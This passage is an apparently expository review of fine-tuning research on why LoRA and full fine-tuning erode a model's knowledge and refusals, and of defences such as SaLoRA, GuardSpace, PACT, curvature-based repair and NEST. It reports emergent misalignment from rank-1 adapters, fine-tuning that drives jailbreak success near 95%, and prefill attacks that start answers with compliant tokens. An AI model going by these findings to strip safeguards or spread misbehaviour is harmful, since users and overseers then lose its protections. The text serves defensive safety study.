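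In an older experiment in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) used both methods to train RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on six classification tasks. Both reached the same accuracy, but the LoRA-trained models remained better at predicting missing words in text like RoBERTa's pretraining data. Learning less therefore cannot explain why LoRA forgot less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

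### Why the results conflict

The most important difference between these experiments is probably the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues chose the rate that gave each method its best new-task score. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced their pattern when it used only that rate. When it also included lower rates, full fine-tuning could learn less and forget less too, and there was always a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. Those models also used the same optimizer for fine-tuning as for pretraining, which the paper presents as an advantage in itself.

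LoRA's results also depend more on the learning rate than full fine-tuning's do. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, using the rate chosen in advance instead of the best rate lowered LoRA's accuracy by 3.4 points, but full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. Using the same learning rate for both methods can therefore leave LoRA undertrained, as in Pandey's study, or overtrained.

Lower rank does not consistently reduce forgetting. Biderman and colleagues found more forgetting at higher ranks, but *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports nearly identical forgetting from rank 1 to rank 32 when the tasks used sufficiently different directions. In those experiments, LoRA's training signal had an effective rank of about 1 whatever the allowed rank, so the extra capacity went largely unused. Forgetting varied somewhat more with rank on real benchmarks.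 Training on a large, difficult dataset, such as billions of tokens of code, may use capacity that a simple task does not.

Methods with the same rank can also cause different amounts of forgetting. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other parameter-efficient methods, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the three exceptions, LoRA caused the most forgetting, after the paper's selection procedure had picked an unusually high learning rate for it. PiSSA, one of the other methods, also trains two thin matrices but starts them from the strongest directions of the original weights. It often caused more forgetting than LoRA even at matched learning rates, a difference that rank alone can't explain.

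**Data and task** determine what the model needs to change and which old abilities are at risk. Biderman and colleagues saw a clear advantage for LoRA on code and little or none on mathematics. They suggest that mathematics in English is closer to the pretraining data than code is. The clinical guidelines were long documents, so training on them may have weakened the model's chat-assistant habits, which multiple-choice questions would not reveal. Refusal training asks for a much simpler change, which may be why LoRA's results there were among its best. Those results do not show that LoRA will protect refusals when a developer later teaches the model medicine.

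### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues propose a way in which low rank could itself cause forgetting. A weight matrix is a sum of parts, each with a strength σ (its singular value) and two singular vectors, an input direction v and an output direction u:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Full fine-tuning mostly makes small adjustments to the existing parts. LoRA often adds a strong new one. An *intruder dimension* is a singular vector y of the updated matrix that resembles none of the original singular vectors xᵢ:

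maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε

where ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. It may seem impossible for a vector to resemble none of the originals when together they span the whole space. But a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, with each of them.

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for intruders among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix. Llama-2-7B models trained with LoRA had them at ranks up to at least 256, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. The LoRA model trained on mathematics had none at rank 2,048. When the researchers varied the learning rate and training time for RoBERTa, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting but no significant relationship with accuracy on the new task.

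To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they took the strongest one in each matrix and scaled it by a factor λ after training:

W_new = W_original + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

The factor λ scales the intruder, so λ = 1 leaves it unchanged and λ = 0 removes it. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, setting λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model, λ = 0.7 reduced forgetting by 33.2% without reducing accuracy. Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting.

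As a control, the researchers shrank original singular vectors of similar strength, and forgetting rose. This rules out a general benefit from shrinking strong directions, but there is still a simpler explanation, that removing any large piece of the update moves the model back towards its original state. To address this, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, kept the size of the update fixed and found that forgetting depended on the layers where the update was strong enough to create an intruder, not on the size of the update.

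Their explanation also accounts for the difference from full fine-tuning. At the same overall size, an update with fewer directions is stronger along each of them. Suppose two updates each have a total squared strength of 100, and an intruder appears in a layer when the strength in any one direction exceeds 5. A rank-1 update produces an intruder because its single direction has a strength of 10, while an update spread equally over 100 directions has a strength of only 1 in each and produces none.

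This finding can be reconciled with that of Mou and colleagues, who credited LoRA's good results to the lack of overlap between its updates and the strongest original directions. Updating a direction that the original matrix hardly used does no harm as long as ordinary text rarely activates it. But if the update is strong enough, even a small component of ordinary text along that direction will change the output noticeably. Mou and colleagues found that their safety updates changed activations little on harmless prompts, so those updates may have avoided this problem.

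The damage from repeated edits could add up. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each LoRA update into the weights before the next task. Each task added its own intruders, and LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, especially at low ranks. Pandey's sequence of tasks gave the opposite result. The most obvious difference is that Shuttleworth and colleagues' LoRA models matched full fine-tuning on the first task, whereas Pandey's had barely learned. Mou and colleagues applied three safety patches in turn with little damage, but three may be too few to reveal a cumulative problem.

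Abonizio and colleagues suggest that intruders caused their model's loss of instruction following, but did not check whether the model had any. In their intruder experiments, Shuttleworth and colleagues measured either predictions of ordinary text or scores on common-sense and science tests, but not refusals. A model could do equally well on both measures after it had stopped refusing.

### One direction can change behaviour broadly

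Even without intruders, a low rank does not guarantee a small effect. The clearest evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on bad answers in one narrow field makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with rank-1 adapters on only nine layers.

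In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment that used a single rank-1 adapter. They trained the adapter for the same model on risky financial advice, then asked the model eight harmless questions, with 50 answers to each. The number of answers that a judge model rated as misaligned rose sharply. The adapter had a scaling constant of α = 256, so under the usual formula, which divides α by the rank, the update is multiplied by 256. Their rank-32 adapters used α = 64, which gives a multiplier of 2. A developer who knows only the rank therefore knows little about an update's strength.

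Rao and colleagues doubt others' claims about how easily this effect reverses and what causes it, but they don't dispute that a rank-1 update can produce it. The misaligned model seemed to recover after about 40 examples of good financial advice and then to resist further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. They also ran StrongREJECT and saw no strong change. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions without becoming much more willing to answer harmful ones, so a refusal test would have missed the problem.

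A larger study shows how much depends on the model and the data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets, with rank-32 LoRA in the standard recipe. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy, using prompts from outside the training topic. Their score for each is

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

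so a rise from 20% to 40% gives a shift of 0.25. These are averages over the datasets for four of the models, with the last two columns in percentage points:

| Model | Average shift | Capability change | Refusal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −4.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

Gemma-3-12B misbehaved more even though its capability scores and refusal rate rose slightly. But its answers became less coherent, which might have alerted someone who read them. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because the adapters reached the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers.

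Most alignment edits use good answers, not deliberately harmful ones, so these rates do not predict how often such edits go wrong. When Domingues and colleagues trained on the same prompts at the same rank but with good answers, misbehaviour hardly increased. What spread beyond the training topic depended on the answers, so a developer cannot infer from a low rank that an edit will stay narrow.

### An experiment that could settle the question

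None of these studies trained models with full fine-tuning and LoRA to the same level of new behaviour and then measured both knowledge and existing refusals. A decisive experiment would start from a chat model that refuses reliably and train it either on refusals to new jailbreaks or on ordinary instructions. For each kind of training, it would compare full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 1, 16 and 256. It would also fully train only the matrices that LoRA adapts, to separate the effect of low rank from the effect of freezing the other weights.

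Each method needs its own search over learning rates, including rates below the one that learns fastest, and the researchers should save checkpoints throughout. For a method m and a target score t on the new behaviour, they would then find

F_m(t) = the smallest loss of earlier learning among runs that reach t

They should choose the runs on one set of questions and measure the loss on another, so that luck does not favour whichever method they tuned more. Comparing F for LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same t removes the advantage of having learned less. The possible explanations predict different results:

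| Source of LoRA's advantage | Expected result at equal target behaviour |
|---|---|
| Low rank | LoRA loses less than both full-rank methods |
| Less learning | All methods lose about the same |
| Frozen layers | Full-rank training of LoRA's matrices does as well as LoRA |

If LoRA loses more than full fine-tuning, the researchers could shrink its intruder dimensions and see whether the gap closes.

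Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning requires several seeds. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, 10 of 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst fully fine-tuned run, but a single lucky LoRA run could have made the two methods look equal. Pandey's forgetting scores had standard deviations of 4.8 points for full fine-tuning and 1.4 for LoRA. With n independent runs of each method, the standard error of the difference in means would be √((4.8² + 1.4²)/n), or 5/√n. Five seeds per method would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 6 points, while detecting a 3-point difference would take about 22.

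The researchers should measure knowledge and refusals separately, because confining an update to a few directions could protect a model's knowledge of history but not its refusals. Changing a single direction can be enough to weaken refusals.

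## Can the damage be prevented cheaply?

If a few directions control most of a model's refusals, a developer could protect the refusals by keeping later edits away from those directions. Several methods do this for weight updates or steering vectors. Others add a penalty during training, repair refusals afterwards, or change the refusals that safety training teaches. All of them reduced harmful answers in their inventors' tests, but few of those tests measured whether the protected models had started refusing harmless requests.

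### Keeping weight updates away from refusals

SafeLoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, trims a finished LoRA update to its safety-related part when the two differ too much. For each layer it starts from the difference

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

between the weights of a chat model and those of its pretrained, unaligned version. If P is the projection onto a subspace derived from V, SafeLoRA replaces the update ΔW with

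PΔW if cos(ΔW, PΔW) < τ, and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

With τ = 0.35, an update with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to its projection loses its component outside the subspace, while an update with a similarity of 0.5 is unchanged.

SafeLoRA assumes that V represents safety, but post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so V must include those changes too. That may be one reason SafeLoRA's benefit varied so much between models and tasks in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' independent test. The method also requires the unaligned model, which a developer may not have.

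Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, measure the directions to protect instead of inferring them from V. They run the original model on about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses and record each layer's output. They then find the 32 strongest directions in those outputs, which form the columns of a matrix U. During fine-tuning, the layer computes

W₀ + CBA, with C = I − UUᵀ

where B and A are the usual thin matrices and W₀ is the original weight matrix minus the adapter's starting value. The fixed matrix C is the "safety module". Because UᵀC = 0, the adapter can't move the layer's output along any of the 32 protected directions, whatever B and A learn. Computing the module and a special starting point for the adapter took about seven minutes, compared with almost three hours of training.

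Li and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on Alpaca's harmless instructions. These are the percentages of harmful AdvBench requests that got an unsafe answer, with rank-16 adapters:

| Model | Original | LoRA | SafeLoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0 | 15.7 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 31.7 |

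SaLoRA built its safety module from 70% of AdvBench and tested it on the other 30%, so the test requests closely resembled the ones used to build it. In Llama-2-7B, at least, the protection carried over to JailbreakBench, a different set of requests, where 37% of answers were unsafe with LoRA and 3–5% with most SaLoRA settings.

The Mistral result is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on everyday instructions made the model safer than it was originally, and Li and colleagues suggest that its safety features grew stronger as other features weakened. If so, the model may also have begun to refuse harmless requests, but they did not test this. The model they trained on commonsense questions kept its ability to learn, averaging 62.9% accuracy compared with 59.2% for LoRA at the same rank. But without the special starting point, SaLoRA learned less than LoRA.

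While SaLoRA restricts what an adapter can output, GuardSpace restricts the inputs to which it can respond. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, collect the activations X that harmful prompts send into each layer and compute K = XXᵀ. The null space of K consists of the directions in which those prompts produce no activation at all. If P projects onto that null space, then PX = 0, and so

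(W₀ + BAP)X = W₀X

Fine-tuning therefore doesn't change the layer's output for harmful prompts. Suppose a layer has two inputs and harmful prompts activate only the first. The projection P deletes the first input before it reaches the adapter, so a harmful prompt with activations (3, 0) gives the adapter nothing to act on. A harmless prompt with activations (3, 2) still gives the adapter (0, 2) to learn from.

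GuardSpace also protects a subspace of the original weights. It splits the product WK into components, freezes the strong ones, which matter most for harmful prompts, and starts the adapter from the 128 weakest. This starting point contributes little to safety. When Zhang and colleagues used GuardSpace to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with some harmful examples mixed in, 3.6% of the model's answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. That rose to 5.2% without the special starting point and to 52.0% without the null-space projection.

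The guarantee is weaker than the equation implies. Zhang and colleagues typically used 520 prompts. At only ten tokens each, these would supply 5,200 activation vectors, while a layer might have 4,096 input dimensions. If the vectors cover every dimension, there is no null space. A usable projection must then treat weakly active directions as inactive, so the layer's output stays only approximately the same. The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful prompts that activate other directions. In one test, protection built from prompts about gender, nationality and religion carried over fully to prompts about disability, but all of these came from the same collection of toxic statements, and jailbreaks could be quite different.

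GuardSpace protected general knowledge well. After fine-tuning on a sentiment task, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 45.8% on MMLU with GuardSpace, compared with 46.1% before fine-tuning and 42.5% after ordinary LoRA. There is less evidence that GuardSpace protects refusals when a developer's data are harmless. On clean GSM8K data, ordinary LoRA raised the rate of unsafe answers only from 4.4% to 8.8%, so GuardSpace, at 2.8%, had little damage to prevent. The main tests also leave out harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A layer designed to treat harmful-looking inputs as it did before fine-tuning might handle these badly.

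Low-rank safeguards are unreliable when the training data are deliberately harmful. In its inventors' main tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, GuardSpace kept unsafe answers below 4%, but on another set of harmful prompts the rate was 18.8%, compared with 15.2% before fine-tuning. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeLoRA with Qwen2.5-7B and found that it gave no protection on two of the three tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that SaLoRA did worse than every other defence they reported.

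### Steering without weakening refusals

AlphaSteer, a method from 2025, applies the null-space idea to activations. Instead of adding the same vector to every activation h, it adds one that depends on h:

h' = h + λMh

It learns the matrix M so that Mh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal direction for harmful ones. The activations for a recipe request therefore stay nearly unchanged, while those for a weapon request are pushed towards refusal. This should avoid most of the capability loss that comes from steering every token. The method is likely to be weakest on prompts that M can't easily classify. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbroken requests can lie close to harmless ones in the activations, so M may fail to push some jailbreaks towards refusal.

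A different problem arises when the developer wants to steer some other behaviour without affecting refusals. The audit in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* had tried removing the part of each vector that overlaps with the refusal direction, but most of the damage remained. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore search for a better direction to remove. If r is a direction of length 1, the corrected vector is

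v* = v − (r · v)r

For example, removing r = (0, 1) from v = (3, 4) leaves (3, 0).

They choose r by minimizing the loss of refusals on harmful prompts, subject to two limits. The corrected vector must change the target behaviour in nearly the same way as the original vector, and it must not make refusals of harmless prompts more likely. Both conditions enter a single objective:

L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε) + λ₂L_false refusal

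Here ε is the largest acceptable change in the steering effect. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ grow while the vector violates a limit and shrink while the vector satisfies it, so the developer doesn't have to balance the three goals by hand. To measure refusal, Li and Kasneci compare the probabilities of tokens such as "I" and "cannot" at the start of the steered and unsteered models' answers.

They tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness under several kinds of jailbreak, including three that they had not used to find r. Average attack success was as follows, in percent:

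| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The correction helped even more in the worst cases. In Llama, steering had raised attack success from 4.7% to as much as 51.2%, and the correction lowered that maximum to 8.3%. The refusal direction that researchers usually extract is evidently not the best one to remove.

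However, the results don't show that r caused the damage. The objective rewards a vector that makes the model refuse *more* than it originally did, and attack success in Qwen2.5-7B fell well below its unsteered level. The correction may therefore be strengthening refusals as well as removing something harmful, so the most important check is for false refusals. Li and Kasneci measured these on 100 everyday instructions and XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and the conference abstract, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, describes the effect as minimal. Li and Kasneci also tested only the three behaviours that were easiest to steer. A developer with dozens of vectors would have to correct each one separately, though forecasts like those of Ong and colleagues might help them decide where to start.

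### Adding a penalty during training

Instead of fixing in advance which directions an update may use, a developer can penalize unwanted changes in what the model does. Researchers call the broader aim *selective generalization*: the model should learn the intended lesson from its training data without also learning an unintended one. A simple way to pursue it is to add a second term to the training objective,

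L = L_task + β × KL(original model ‖ fine-tuned model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions have moved from the original's on a separate set of examples. If those examples are harmful requests with refusals, the penalty discourages the model from forgetting how to refuse. A larger β gives stronger protection but can slow down learning, and the penalty directly protects only the behaviours that the developer thought to include.

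Wang and colleagues apply a penalty of this kind to only 50 tokens, in a method called PACT. To find the tokens, they compare a chat model with its pretrained version on the chat model's answers to harmful requests. For each token they average

(probability under the chat model) − (probability under the pretrained model)

and keep the 50 with the largest values. In Qwen2.5-7B these include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "Such". The tokens clearly affect refusals. When Wang and colleagues raised their probabilities in the pretrained model, attack success fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the probabilities of random tokens made almost no difference.

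During fine-tuning, PACT penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of these tokens, with larger penalties for the tokens that matter most. Nearly all the reported tests use training data that is 10% harmful. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning raised attack success on HarmBench from 7% to about 95% for all three fine-tuning tasks. With PACT, attack success was 13.5% to 29.5%, and accuracy on the new tasks was 0.8 to 3.1 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

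Restricting the penalty to a small set of tokens accounts for little of that gain. On a news-classification task, attack success was 73.0% with a penalty covering the whole vocabulary and 69.0% with one restricted to the 50 tokens. Weighting the tokens lowered it to 51.5%. Attack success fell most, to 10.5%, when Wang and colleagues changed the predictions that the fine-tuned model had to match. They mixed in the original model's predictions for the same answer without the user's request, because even the original model can continue a harmful answer when given the harmful request and the start of the answer.

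That step addresses a problem that harmless data mostly don't cause. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on news classification alone, PACT's penalty prevented almost no damage, with HarmBench attack success at 6% compared with 8% under ordinary training, but it lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%. General instructions such as Alpaca, which weaken refusals much more often, would have been a better test. The main evaluation also doesn't measure over-refusal, an obvious risk for a method that keeps words like "cannot" probable. And PACT takes more compute than the projections, since a frozen copy of the original model has to process every training answer twice.

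### Repairing refusals afterwards

A developer who has already fine-tuned a model might prefer to restore its refusals without losing the new skill. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, treat this as a constrained problem. They want to make harmful text less probable, which means raising the model's loss on it, while the loss on useful data rises by no more than a small amount. Their update is approximately

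Δθ = H⁻¹∇L_harmful

The gradient ∇L_harmful points in the direction that raises the loss on harmful text fastest. H is the curvature of the loss on useful data, which describes how sharply that loss rises as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ shrinks the step where useful behaviour is sensitive to changes in the weights. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 1) and the curvatures are 100 and 1, the step is (0.01, 1), so nearly all the change goes to the weight that matters less for the new task.

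H is far too large to compute for a whole model. Bach and colleagues change only the LoRA weights and estimate the curvature from about ten pairs of small steps and the resulting changes in gradient. Three rounds of repair were enough. After fine-tuning on Dolly's general instructions, these were the percentages of AdvBench requests that got harmful answers:

| Model | Original | LoRA | SaLoRA | Repaired |
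|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 25.5 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 24.7 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The repair and the evaluation used harmful requests from different datasets, so these results are better evidence of generalization than results from a defence built and tested on the same source. Other capabilities mostly held up, and Qwen's GSM8K score recovered from 60.2% to 75.1%, close to its original 76.4%. The repair slightly weakened the new skill, raising the loss on held-out Dolly examples by 0.1 to 0.2 in each model.

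The repair did not fully restore refusals, though. When Bach and colleagues started Llama-3.1-8B's answers with the first four tokens of a compliant reply, attack success was 47.4% in the original model, 78.4% after LoRA and 63.0% after repair, so the repair recovered about half of the lost resistance. Repair was also less complete after full fine-tuning, where the rate of harmful answers was still 10.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and 22.5% in Llama-2-7B.

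Bach and colleagues argue that the repair works because fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour without erasing it. This resembles Cao and colleagues' finding that models can still recognize harmful requests after their refusals weaken. But Bach and colleagues' evidence is weaker than it looks, because it consists mainly of correlations above 0.85 between the original and fine-tuned models' losses on individual harmful examples. A correlation stays the same when every loss shifts by the same amount. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful text by 3, the correlation would be 1, even though the model had become much more likely to write all of them.

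Raising the loss on harmful text also doesn't teach a model what to write instead. In Bach and colleagues' comparison, a simpler method raised that loss much further but still left 22% of answers harmful. They had people review the automatic safety labels, which guards against some misclassified gibberish. The main tests don't show whether the repaired models became more reluctant to answer harmless questions.

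### Teaching refusals that last

The remedies so far are designed to preserve the original refusals as they are. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that the refusals themselves are part of the problem. Models often learn to answer every harmful request with nearly the same sentence, such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that." Zhang and colleagues suspect that this sentence is easy to learn and to overwrite because it has little connection with the request.

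The gradients at the start of safety training give some support for this. Fixed refusals produced a gradient of size 59 in the model's output layer, similar to the 54 produced by an arbitrary fixed sentence. Answers written for the particular request produced a gradient of only 7, because the model already assigned such text a fairly high probability.

The NEST method (Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets) replaces the stock refusals in the training data. An instruction-tuned model analyses why each request is harmful, then uses that analysis to write a safe response. If the request is for help with a phishing email, the response might explain the harm to victims and offer to describe how to recognize such emails.

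Zhang and colleagues trained three pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, then on another 10,000 harmless instructions. They compared NEST with stock refusals and with the ordinary answers of an instruction-tuned model. In this table, the last column is the rise divided by the share of answers that were safe before the later training:

| Model and safe answers | Harmful before (%) | Harmful after (%) | Rise (points) | Net share of safe answers lost |
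|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, stock | 49.3 | 74.8 | 25.6 | 50% |
| Ordinary | 46.5 | 63.8 | 17.3 | 32% |
| NEST | 28.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 | 42% |
| **Mistral-7B**, stock | 23.9 | 86.5 | 62.6 | 82% |
| Ordinary | 18.3 | 73.2 | 54.9 | 67% |
| NEST | 10.5 | 70.1 | 59.6 | 67% |
| **Llama-3-8B**, stock | 41.9 | 79.8 | 38.0 | 65% |
| Ordinary | 37.7 | 68.7 | 31.0 | 50% |
| NEST | 35.1 | 60.6 | 25.5 | 39% |

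NEST ended with the lowest rate of harmful answers in all three models, but in Qwen this was because it started lower. Its rate was 20 points below that of stock refusals at the start and 16 points below at the end, so harmful answers rose slightly more with NEST. In Mistral, most of the final gap was also there from the start. In Llama, most of it appeared during the later training, when the gap grew from 7 points to 19.

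Measuring the rise in points is a little unfair to NEST, because a model that starts with more safe answers has more to lose. In every model, NEST lost a smaller share of its safe answers than stock refusals did. But compared with the ordinary answers of an instruction-tuned model, it did worse in Qwen, about the same in Mistral and better only in Llama. The experiments are therefore good evidence that fixed refusals are fragile, but only mixed evidence that NEST's explanations last longer than the varied refusals a chat model already gives.

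A second set of experiments used DPO. NEST chose the preferred and rejected answers from the model's own, favouring safe answers that were also helpful. This made little difference to how well refusals survived later training on harmless instructions. After that training, harmful answers were only 2 to 4 points less common than with the dataset's original pairs. They had increased less with NEST in Mistral (71.1 points compared with 75.3) but more in Alpaca-7B (26.3 compared with 20.5) and Vicuna-7B (42.3 compared with 41.0).

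The result in Llama-3-8B did hold when the later training was on GSM8K. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with NEST and from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock refusals. Zhang and colleagues also tested over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts. Before the later training, the model refused 9.6% of them with NEST and 9.2% with stock refusals, so NEST's lower rate of harmful answers did not come from refusing everything.

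The NEST experiments did not isolate which feature of the refusals helps. NEST's refusals averaged about 70 words, compared with 17 for stock refusals, and were also more varied and more closely tied to the request. Testing long but generic refusals, and short but specific ones, would help to separate these explanations.

Longer explanations could also reveal information useful to someone with bad intentions. By one measure of actionable harmful content, NEST did best, with 20.8% of answers above the threshold, compared with 23.5% for stock refusals. At a stricter threshold, NEST did worse than stock refusals, at 5.2% compared with 4.0%. No answer that the judge classed as a refusal contained such content, so the difference came from requests that the model answered.
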